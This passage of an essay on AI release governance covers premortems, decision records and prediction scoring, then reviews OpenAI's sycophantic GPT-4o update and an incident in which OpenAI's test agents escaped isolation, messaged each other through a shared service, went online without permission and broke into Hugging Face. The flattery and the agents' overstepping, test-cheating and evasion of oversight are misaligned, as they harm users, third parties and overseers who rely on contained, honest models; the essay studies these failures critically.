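This is the most encouraging result for anyone planning a release, because the participants were professionals and the hidden problems were real. But brainstorming is a weak baseline, and the experiment didn't test whether a premortem adds anything to red-teaming and an internal safety review, which an AI company would want to know. The advantage may also be smaller over a more similar exercise. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared premortems with imagining a worst case, and 72 people working alone produced about as many reasons and solutions with either method. In a later experiment with 82 people, the premortem produced more reasons.

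### Does lower confidence help?

Several experiments measured whether a premortem makes people less sure of a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only and a general critique. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list.

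The students then came up with solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. That group may have improved the plan and known it. Or writing down solutions may be reassuring whether or not they are any good, in which case a release team might end its premortem feeling better about a plan it had barely changed. The experiment measured confidence in the plan, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. One of the researchers had also invented the method, which is a small reason for caution.

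Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott described two smaller experiments in their 2020 poster *Premortem*. In the first, they asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university saying that there had been a possible security breach and they had five days to change their passwords. Some students imagined that this plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure, with a large effect (d = 0.81, or about four-fifths of a standard deviation). In the second, 43 students did a premortem either alone or with group discussion, and they found no significant difference in confidence between the two formats. With so few people, they could easily have missed a modest difference. They concluded that premortems led to better idea generation, but the poster's results cover only the students' confidence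 and how well they thought they understood the plan.

Lower confidence after a premortem is an improvement only if people were overconfident beforehand. Nobody in these experiments carried out the plan, so nobody could check whether the lower ratings were more accurate than the original ones. A premortem would presumably reduce confidence in an excellent plan too.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found that imagining failure reduced people's confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but also made them more likely to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. The paper covers three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total: 937 predicted basketball playoffs, 708 predicted fantasy football results, 615 set themselves health goals and 85 solved anagrams. Depending on the study, the comparison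 groups imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

These were individuals thinking about their own results, and a team might behave differently. Still, a team at an AI company could similarly blame the imagined failure on an exceptionally skilled attacker or an unfair journalist. A facilitator can ask for at least one cause that the company controls, and McDermott's last question, about what each person can do, serves a similar purpose.

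### Changed plans

A premortem can lower confidence and produce a long list of reasons for failure without affecting what anyone does. Gandhi and colleagues gave people a chance to act after the exercise, for example by doing more research or updating a prediction. Those who had done a premortem were no more likely to take that chance.

An experiment with army cadets had a better result. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 members of an officer training programme at Michigan Tech worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short version of the premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. This is the only one of these experiments that counted the mistakes people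 made when carrying out their plans. However, the cadets found out quickly whether a plan had worked, whereas a company may wait months to learn that a safeguard was inadequate.

Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied premortems on projects closer to a software release. Ten teams, with 68 members in total, held premortems early in a year-long project to build a game. On average, a team listed 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. One of the most common reasons was that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branches, but surprisingly few teams simplified their games.

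All ten teams did a premortem, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without one. It does show that people can identify a problem, write down the solution and carry on as before. The game teams were probably attached to their extra levels, as AI companies are to their launch dates. A developer that wants to know whether its premortem worked should compare the plan before and after the session rather than count the problems listed.

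### How premortems become empty

Klein has worried about this himself. In 2019, he and the investors Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson wrote an unpublished paper, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*. Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, which introduces an interview with the three men, describes the paper as a detailed look at how to do the exercise properly.

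A premortem is most obviously empty when it can't affect the decision. Koller and Lovallo say that teams should hold one after deciding to go ahead, to reduce the risks rather than reopen the question, because people can then raise concerns without seeming to attack the project. That is sensible for a new office building, but it would let a frontier AI company say it had held a premortem even though the exercise couldn't have led to the most important possible conclusion, that the company shouldn't release the model.

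*Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes a version that suits releases better. The experts make a decision, assume that it was wrong, and explain why, first individually and then as a group. If the company treats the decision as provisional until the end of the session, people get most of the safety that Koller and Lovallo want and can still stop the release.

In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) draw on experience of American defence planning. Miller led a team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts and strategies, and they say it learned something new from every premortem. They are judging their own work, but they also acknowledge what can go wrong. Opponents inside the government may use the list of problems to attack the plan, or someone may leak the list to the press or Congress. Participants may also use the exercise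 to weaken the plan, or drag it out by trying to eliminate every risk.

Their solution was to hold premortems quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. An AI company has similar reasons for secrecy, and a lawyer could also use the list against it after an accident. But without a written record, the company can say after an incident that nobody could have foreseen it, and an employee who did foresee it can't prove otherwise. People can also easily forget the answers they promised. A reasonable compromise is to record every reason for failure and its answer but leave out who raised it. That protects candour inside the company, though a lawyer could still use the record against it.

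Miller and Rosenblum's point about watering down also matters, because a team that adds a safeguard for every entry on its list may end up with a product that hospitals can't use. The team should be able to answer some entries by saying that the failure is unlikely and the remedy isn't worthwhile, as long as someone signs the answer.

Vague reasons are another bad sign. McDermott tells people to get more specific than "budget, time, or management". "The safeguards failed" is equally useless, because nobody can fix it. A more useful reason is "The safeguards failed on long conversations in Portuguese, which we never tested", because someone can then run those tests.

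### Premortems at AI developers

Writers on responsible AI have recommended the method for years. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), for instance, proposed using premortems to foresee and plan for worst cases. But no frontier developer appears to have published a premortem of a release.

Published accounts of release decisions mostly concern what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples of developers assessing whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that further testing would show the model had reached such a level. This is a cautious way to decide which safeguards a model needs, but it doesn't require anyone to imagine the release failing despite them.

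Companies may hold premortems in private, as Miller and Rosenblum did, so the absence of published ones is only weak evidence that they don't. A developer could easily clear this up by stating in its system card whether it held a premortem and what it changed as a result.

### Premortems written by language models

Language models might seem well suited to writing premortems because they have no careers to protect. Researchers have tested several versions of this idea, but none of their experiments involved a release decision.

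Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 ways of prompting four 2024 models to forecast 100 events, including a premortem. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, where lower is better. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. The premortem improved the score by 0.008, which was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.774).

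Results are better when the model has to avoid specific mistakes in its own output. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models list possible harms, consequences and precautions before answering a question. On a test of professional ethics, this lowered the harmfulness score of the small model Qwen-3-8B from 3.12 to 2.02 on a scale of 1 to 5. A simple instruction to be safe lowered it to 2.39, about two-thirds of that improvement. *SIMMER* (2026) tested plans that a computer can execute. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 considered the consequences of each step in turn, their plans had 69–80% fewer failures of the kinds tested. Criticising the plan as a whole reduced failures by just over 40%. Human teams might also benefit more from a short premortem for each stage of a release than from a single one for the entire plan, although nobody seems to have tested this.

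In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to rely on a model's first list. They define a crux as a question on which a model's separate attempts at the same problem disagree, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They asked models to name the cruxes of a forecast in advance, then compared these with the cruxes that emerged when a model made the forecast many times. They grouped similar questions and measured the share of groups that contained both predicted and emergent cruxes. For 59 college basketball games, the share was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% if the labels were shuffled at random. For 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, where one of the eleven prompts was a premortem, it was 39.9%, compared with 70.9%.

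The models were therefore worse than chance at predicting what their own forecasts would depend on. Most of them were small, and a larger model might do better. The researchers also counted every crux equally, so the missing ones may not have been the most important. But their results suggest that a company using a model for this purpose should run it many times and look at where the answers differ. Members of Klein's teams similarly write alone before anyone speaks. Staff should also finish their own lists before seeing the model's, or they may spend the session agreeing with it.

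## Recording a release decision and reviewing it on a set date

People forget the warnings a premortem produces, or misremember who gave them. By the time anyone asks whether a release was a good idea, the managers who approved it know how it went and will probably remember having expected it. A decision record preserves what they thought before they knew the outcome.

Companies in other industries already keep similar records. As Ziosi and colleagues note, risk-management standards require organisations to record the results of a risk assessment and review them at a suitable level. In safety-critical fields, a company often also has to show that it couldn't reasonably have reduced the risk further. But these records mainly cover the company's reasons for going ahead, and a reviewer also needs to know what nearly stopped it.

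### What the record must hold

For the invented developer's staged release, the record might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Give the model to 12 hospitals and 40 security firms on 1 March |
| **Options rejected** | Release to everyone: the tests against determined attackers are unfinished. Six-week delay: criminals are attacking hospitals now. Hospitals only: most of them rely on the security firms for repairs |
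| **Evidence seen** | Results of the ordinary safety tests, with dates and the exact version of the model. Staff have no results yet from determined attackers, and none in any language but English |
| **Predictions** | Five, each with a probability and a deadline of 1 June |
| **Dissent** | The head of monitoring wanted to start with hospitals only, because she has two people on duty at night. Answer: hire two more before launch |
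| **Conditions for reversal** | Suspend access within 24 hours if a customer attacks anyone with the model, or if testers get past the safeguards twice in a week |
| **Review** | 1 June, led by someone who didn't work on the release |

The person who most favored a rejected option should write its entry, because others can easily describe it so poorly that choosing it seems unreasonable. The entry on evidence should include what staff didn't have, so that a reviewer can distinguish gaps staff knowingly accepted from those they overlooked.

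Predictions have to be as specific as the reasons in a good premortem, so that people can't later dispute whether they came true. "No customer will break the usage rules before 1 June" is fine if someone attaches a probability to it.

Conditions for reversing a release decision are worth settling early because they will be inconvenient when they apply. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reason to loosen a rule, but wants a much higher standard for doing so in response to a pending event.

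A record can also have an expiry condition. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, plus a certain amount of further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues also point out that a regulator could use old safety cases to judge whether a developer had been negligent. The developer's best defence might then be a written answer to each doubt.

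### What developers published in 2026

A system card records the evidence for a release decision well but most other parts of the decision badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, reports results from a wide range of pre-release tests and concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It also has a dated list of corrections.

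Risk Reports come closer to a decision record because they also give the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Under its July policy, Anthropic must then follow the safeguards it describes in them or report any deviations. According to GovAI, Anthropic can use the reports to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change its assessment. The section is close to a list of conditions for reversing a release decision, but a company can change its assessment of a model and still keep it in use.

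The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the options it rejected, checkable predictions with probabilities, or its employees' objections. Those objections may exist in writing, because internal feedback on the report goes to the chief executive, the board and the trust, but that feedback isn't public. According to thezvi, the August 2026 report includes a critique by Claude, Anthropic's own model. One of Claude's concerns, which he shares, is that a company that knows what it will measure may end up managing the measurement. Including some criticism is good, but Claude is an odd choice for the only published dissenter, since the report is partly about whether Claude is trustworthy.

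Decisions not to release a model need records too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and had no plan to release it. thezvi suggested that the model might be too specialised, too dangerous, or too helpful to competitors. Recording which of these reasons decided the matter would let someone check a few months later whether it still applied.

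Published evidence may also be too limited for an outsider to review the decision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR (2026) also said it would probably have disagreed with the section's conclusion from the evidence in the original report alone. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on five passages that the public version of the report leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

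Even less is known about how companies decide to let their own staff use a model. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for such decisions. They also note that the European Union's code of practice asks companies to give their reasons for proceeding with deployment in general. These reasons are useful, but they are the part of the record that a company would write even if the code did not ask for it.

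### Judging the decision before looking at the outcome

The review date should come soon enough for the review to be useful. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports can be up to 30 days out of date when published. The August 2026 report described the position as of 15 July, a gap that thezvi thought would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. To avoid relying on scheduled reports alone, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed.

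On the review date, someone who won't be judging the decision puts together a file containing only the record and the evidence as they stood when the decision was made. The reviewers read the file and write down whether the decision-makers considered the realistic options, whether the evidence supported the choice, whether they could easily have learned more, and whether they answered the objections. The reviewers then call the decision sound or unsound, or say that they can't tell from the record, which is also a useful criticism.

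Hiding the outcome from reviewers is easy for an obscure internal decision but nearly impossible for a famous release. A company can bring in outsiders, remove the model's name and mix the file with records of other releases. If the reviewers still recognise the release, they should have to support each criticism with evidence that was in the file when the decision was made. For example, they could cite a warning from the head of monitoring that the team needed more staff, followed by a failure to hire anyone, but they couldn't just say that the company should have seen the problem coming.

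The reviewers learn what happened only after that, and then they compare it with the predictions. They should also list important events that nobody predicted, because a forecast score doesn't cover them.

Last, the reviewers decide what to change, and it helps to consider the release separately from the company's decision process. The company may need to reverse a sound decision because circumstances have changed, even if nobody did anything wrong. If an unsound decision turned out well, the release may need no change, but the company should still fix the process because the next decision made that way could end badly.

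Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, after originally rating it "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models when it wrote its February report. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this gap had raised real-world risk, but finding it made the company think similar unknown problems were more likely.

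Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the old rating in public. The case also shows a limit of judging from the record alone, since reviewers would have found nothing about those platforms in the file. They would have had a better chance if the file had listed every place where people could use the models, with the filters running in each, because a colleague might then have noticed one missing. The February report itself looked back very little. According to its table of contents, the section on past roadmap progress and deployment decisions starts on page 91, the same page as the appendices. That is excusable in the first report of its kind, and later ones will have more to review.

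Reviewers can also respond to a failure by changing the rule. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its scaling policy, and the entry for October 2024 includes a review of how well the company had followed the first version. Anthropic found four shortfalls and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. In one case, where some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, it began tracking such gaps. In the other three, it changed or clarified the policy. For instance, after staff finished one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic's reason was that rushing makes the tests worse, which may well be true. But a company that rewrites every rule it breaks can find fewer shortfalls in its next review without having improved its practices.

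It is better to record what changed and what was given up. In May 2026, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase of some ambitious security research in its public safety roadmap from 15 May to 30 September. It said it wanted the staff to work on another goal that would do more for safety. A reviewer can check in October whether that goal did more for safety.

### Scoring the predictions

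The Brier score, which the previous section mentioned as a measure of language models' forecasts, works equally well for people's. Let pᵢ be the probability that the team gave to prediction i, and let oᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For N predictions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Here are the invented developer's five predictions after three months:

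| Prediction | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining tests finish within six weeks | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The tests find a weakness serious enough to suspend access | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| A customer breaks the rules on use | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| Hospitals repair at least half of the reported flaws within 30 days | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
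| A competitor releases an equally good flaw-finder | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.51, so the score is 1.51 ÷ 5 = 0.302. That is worse than the 0.25 the team would have scored by writing 50% all five times.

The score looks bad mainly because of one customer, who accounts for more than half of the total. If that customer had behaved, the third gap would have been 0.01 and the score a respectable 0.142. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the miss doesn't prove that 10% was wrong.

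The individual lines are more useful than the average. Someone warned in the premortem that the model might find more flaws than the hospitals could repair, but the team still gave the hospitals a 70% chance of keeping up. A reviewer should ask how the team handled that warning.

Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected Brier score by writing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but writes p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. For rare events, however, understating the probability raises the expected score very little. A manager who privately believes that a disaster has a 2% chance and writes 0.1% adds only 0.00036 to the expected score for that prediction.

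This makes the score nearly useless for checking estimates of catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that limits the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people to one in ten million per year. Nobody could check such a figure by waiting to see whether the event happens, so reviewers have to examine the reasoning behind it and score predictions about more common events that would come first, such as how often testers get past the safeguards.

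### What twenty releases can prove

Suppose a developer says each of its releases has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. It makes twenty releases, and three of them cause serious incidents. Since it should have expected only one, its critics will say that it badly underestimated the risk.

They may be right, but the developer could also have been unlucky. If the 5% estimate is correct and the releases are independent, the chance of no incidents in twenty releases is 0.95²⁰, or 35.85%. The chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or 37.74%, and the chance of exactly two is 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸, or 18.87%. The chance of three or more is therefore about 7.5%. Among forty developers with equally accurate estimates, about three would have a record this bad.

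A developer can also have a good record despite underestimating the risk. If it estimates a 5% risk of an incident per release and the true risk is 10%, there is still a 68% chance of two or fewer incidents in twenty releases and a 12% chance of none. A clean record over twenty releases therefore doesn't show that the 5% estimate was right.

Real releases are harder to learn from than these because they aren't independent. Several models may share a safeguard, and if it fails, they can all cause incidents at once. A company that released a model every month would also need 20 months to collect the sample, and it would learn little about its last model from its first. Scoring five smaller predictions per release would give it a hundred results, but results from the same release would tend to be correlated. With so little independent data, a company has to learn mostly from reading individual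 decisions closely.

### OpenAI's review of the flattering GPT-4o

In 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its decision to release it. The company reviewed the update because it had gone wrong, rather than on a set date, but the account included much of what a decision record would contain.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering, and according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it also supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

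OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday. The company blamed the flattery on having "focused too much on short-term feedback" when it adjusted the model's personality, and didn't mention that anyone had doubted the update before release. It disclosed those doubts three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores used to teach a model what kinds of response to give. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

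Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, including those about behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model at length, and some said that this one "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while and its researchers were studying related problems.

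OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on its testers' impressions. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed, and thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers who had talked to the model.

A reviewer who didn't know the outcome might have judged OpenAI's decision to release the update more leniently, since the test results were good and the testers' unease was vague. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its review doesn't mention how often testers had found the others slightly off too. Ignoring the testers' doubts was reckless if they had never raised any before, but if they raised them every time, the company could learn little from them.

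Criticising the missing test relies less on hindsight, because staff already knew about the risk and could have looked for it. OpenAI also described its choice as launching or withholding, but it could have continued the small trial for another week and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. An entry for rejected options would have given somebody a reason to suggest that.

OpenAI said it would make several changes:

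- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its other tests and user trials, and give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
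- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't proactively announced this one because it expected the effect to be small.

The problem stayed in the news after the review. Kashmir Hill wrote in the *New York Times* about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* then revisited the April update.

Outsiders can check some of the promises better than others. Anyone can read the release notes for a later update and see whether they list its limitations. A sycophancy score in a later system card would show that OpenAI runs the test, but not that a bad score can stop a launch. OpenAI's delay of parts of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 doesn't show that either, because the concern was hacking. The most important promise was to let testers' doubts block a release that users like, and outsiders can check that only if OpenAI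 describes a case where it happened. OpenAI didn't set a date for reporting back on any of the promises.

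## Reconstructing an incident and the human decisions around it

When OpenAI reviewed the flattering version of GPT-4o, it knew which decision had gone wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face was harder to review because reviewers had to find the relevant choices before they could judge them. Several groups of staff had made those choices over two months, and probably none of them thought they were deciding anything about another company's security.

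### The steps of a review

1. Decide whether the event needs a review and how serious it is. The company should write down the triggers beforehand, and the severity level should reflect what could have happened as well as the harm done.
2. Preserve the evidence before repairing anything. This includes transcripts, system logs and staff messages.
3. Build a timeline that keeps what happened separate from what staff knew at the time.
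4. Mark the decision points, which are the moments when someone could have acted differently, including those when nobody did anything. For each one, ask what people knew, who knew it, what their options were and whether their choice was reasonable without hindsight.
5. List the safeguards that should have prevented the harm. Some will have failed, some will have been missing, and some may have worked until a person overruled them.
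6. Agree on changes, each with an owner, a date and a way to check that it works.

OpenAI's governance framework from May already described a process like this. The company published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on 26 August, and concluded that the behaviour of AI agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Normally researchers deal with an agent that cheats on a test and security staff deal with an intruder in the network, but in this incident the agents that cheated were also the intruders.

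The second step went fairly well. When responders found in early July that agents had taken over an internal service, they preserved its storage before rebuilding it. The rebuild cleared the message board the agents had been using, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists deleting the messages as part of the response. OpenAI later quoted a message from 12 May, so at least some of them survived.

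### Blameless review and its limits

Many software companies hold blameless reviews, in which nobody is punished for giving an honest account of a mistake. Reviewers assume that each person's choice made sense to them at the time, and try to find out why. Companies do this partly because only the people on call can describe how an alert looked to them, and they may not be frank if they could be fired for their answer. The approach also keeps reviewers from stopping too early. A finding that the engineer should have stopped the test, even if true, doesn't explain why a competent engineer let it run or show whether the next one would do the same.

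Critics object that a company can use blameless review to hide who was responsible. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called the incident a "foreseeable governance failure" because OpenAI had chosen what to build, how to test it and which safeguards to leave off. A blameless review protects the engineer on call, who usually deserves it, but it may also protect the executives who decided how many people would be on call and what they were allowed to switch off.

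Reviewers can avoid much of this by leaving out names but keeping roles. They can write "The head of testing approved the restart after reading the security team's summary", which lets the board see whose judgement to examine without humiliating anyone. This protection shouldn't extend to someone who destroys logs or lies to the reviewers, and it shouldn't prevent a separate inquiry into whether senior managers did their jobs.

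OpenAI's report names none of the staff involved, although OpenAI doesn't call it blameless. The report describes them as "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. These descriptions are too vague to show who had the authority to stop the tests.

### What staff knew, and when

The agents found flaws in a shared service for installing software and used them to exchange messages and reach the internet. They later broke into Hugging Face with the help of login credentials they had found online. The table compares what OpenAI's staff saw and did with what the company's investigation later found.

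| Date (2026) | What staff saw or did | What the investigation found later |
|---|---|---|
| **Around 26 May** | A team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | Agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face logins that day |
| **27 June** | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop | Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before |
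| **5–6 July** | After an outage, responders found the takeover, shut the service down and rebuilt it | The leaders of the response hadn't grasped how much the agents were communicating |
| **7 July** | Hacking tests resumed | Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July |
| **11–13 July** | Staff apparently noticed nothing | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| **17 July** | A day after Hugging Face announced an attack, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe | OpenAI's agents were the attackers |
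| **19 July** | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 | In between, agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems |
| **20 July** | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised them from its own investigation | |

OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. In that first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention any earlier warnings. Willison's timeline, taken from the company's 5 August talk at the Black Hat security conference, includes neither the May sighting nor the June alert.

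Both appear in the text of the August report, but not in the table of events at the end. The table covers the agents' hacking almost minute by minute in places, but omits the May sighting, the judgement of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. A reviewer who used it as a timeline would miss these three events, which were the best opportunities to prevent the break-in.

### Was stopping reasonable without hindsight?

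In late May, the team could have let the work continue, closed the route to the internet, paused the affected runs or told the security staff. Stopping all training might have been excessive. OpenAI says that most cheating by its models involves finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of code, so the team may have thought this was another such case. But the team could already see that agents were online without permission, and reporting that would have taken one message. It should at least have done so and closed the route. The team may have reported it, but OpenAI doesn't say.

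The missed chance affected later models too. According to Willison, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to the same service. The August report confirms that the research model behind most of the attack was trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available.

The judgement of 27 June is harder to defend. Staff attributed the alert to ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which the agents were trying to exploit software flaws. A hacking test will naturally set off hacking alarms, and nothing in the report suggests that staff knew anyone outside the company was in danger. However, they had also worked out that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network, neither of which was supposed to be part of the test. Once staff knew the agents had gone outside the test, its focus on hacking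 was a reason to worry more, because these agents had permission to practise attacks and fewer safeguards than usual.

They could have stopped that run and repeated it later, or cut it off from the shared service while they investigated. Either would have been reasonable given what they knew, even if it had proved unnecessary. There may be facts in their favour that OpenAI hasn't published. Perhaps the same tool raised dozens of false alarms a week. Or perhaps their instructions were to stop a test only if it affected customers, in which case whoever wrote the instructions made the worse mistake. The report also says staff "advised" against the need to stop, but not whom they advised.

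On 5 July, responders stopped the activity by taking the service offline, revoking the agents' credentials and closing the known routes. They also told the software's maker about the flaw. The questionable decision was to resume the tests two days later. Repairing the flaw and restarting would have been defensible after an ordinary break-in, but the intruders here were OpenAI's own models. The company was about to give them the same task again, and models that had found one unknown flaw might well find another.

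OpenAI could have resumed only its less dangerous tests, or run the others without the shared service. The leaders of the response might have insisted on one of these options if they had understood the message board. Other people in the company had seen it in May and June, so the leaders could have learned about it by asking whether anyone had seen these agents behave oddly before. Many competent managers would have made the same mistake knowing only what the leaders knew, but the restart was unsound given what they could readily have learned.

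Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July gave them another chance. It described an attack by autonomous AI agents, less than two weeks after OpenAI had evicted its own agents from an internal system. Someone who knew both facts should have asked whether the attackers might be OpenAI's, but the staff who contacted Hugging Face may have known only one. By then it was too late to prevent the break-in, but the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems.

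Three days later, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first shutdowns. The report doesn't explain how staff spent that time. Some delay is understandable, because the alert concerned unusual use of internal accounts and staff first had to trace it to a test. But the agents gained more access while staff investigated. Responders needn't be sure of the cause before they pause a test, because if they find nothing wrong after an hour, they have only delayed the test by an hour.

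The test environment's isolation failed. OpenAI had deliberately left off the protections it uses in its public products, and its monitors of models' reasoning didn't cover these tests. The security tool worked on 27 June, but people decided its warning didn't require them to stop.

### What OpenAI established and what it left out

The August report establishes that staff saw warnings in May and June, that a test continued after the second warning, and that the leaders of the July response didn't understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, especially as its earlier accounts hadn't mentioned them. The security company CrowdStrike helped check key findings.

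Press reports sometimes claimed more than this. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company "knew as far back as late May" that its models were getting online. A team knew, but that doesn't mean the company's leaders did. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also goes too far, because OpenAI said only that the signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. "Failed to act on" describes May and June better than "missed", because staff did notice the warnings.

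OpenAI published two versions of the admission on the same day. The technical report says the early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should" have. The blog post also says that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The blog post's account is much more useful, because a response that was merely possible may not have been anyone's duty.

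The most serious gap is the reasoning of the people involved. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026), whom the previous section called thezvi, complained that the report includes no employees' reasoning and asked who at OpenAI knew what, and when. He also wrote that the team in May decided not to interfere or pass the information up. That may be right, but the report doesn't establish it. If the team kept quiet, OpenAI needs a rule requiring people to report, but another reporting rule won't help if the team sent a warning that nobody read.

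OpenAI also doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July, or what evidence they had that it was safe. Outside investigators couldn't fill most of these gaps, because OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7–13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period starts on the day of the restart and excludes both earlier warnings.

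Forlini also noticed that OpenAI hadn't published the prompt its researchers gave the agents. The prompt would show whether the agents disobeyed a clear instruction to stay inside the test or were never given one, in which case the people who wrote it also had a decision to explain. She criticised the report for having no code and no examples of the agents' real messages, unlike Hugging Face's own account. OpenAI's blog post did quote a number of messages, so this second complaint is less important.

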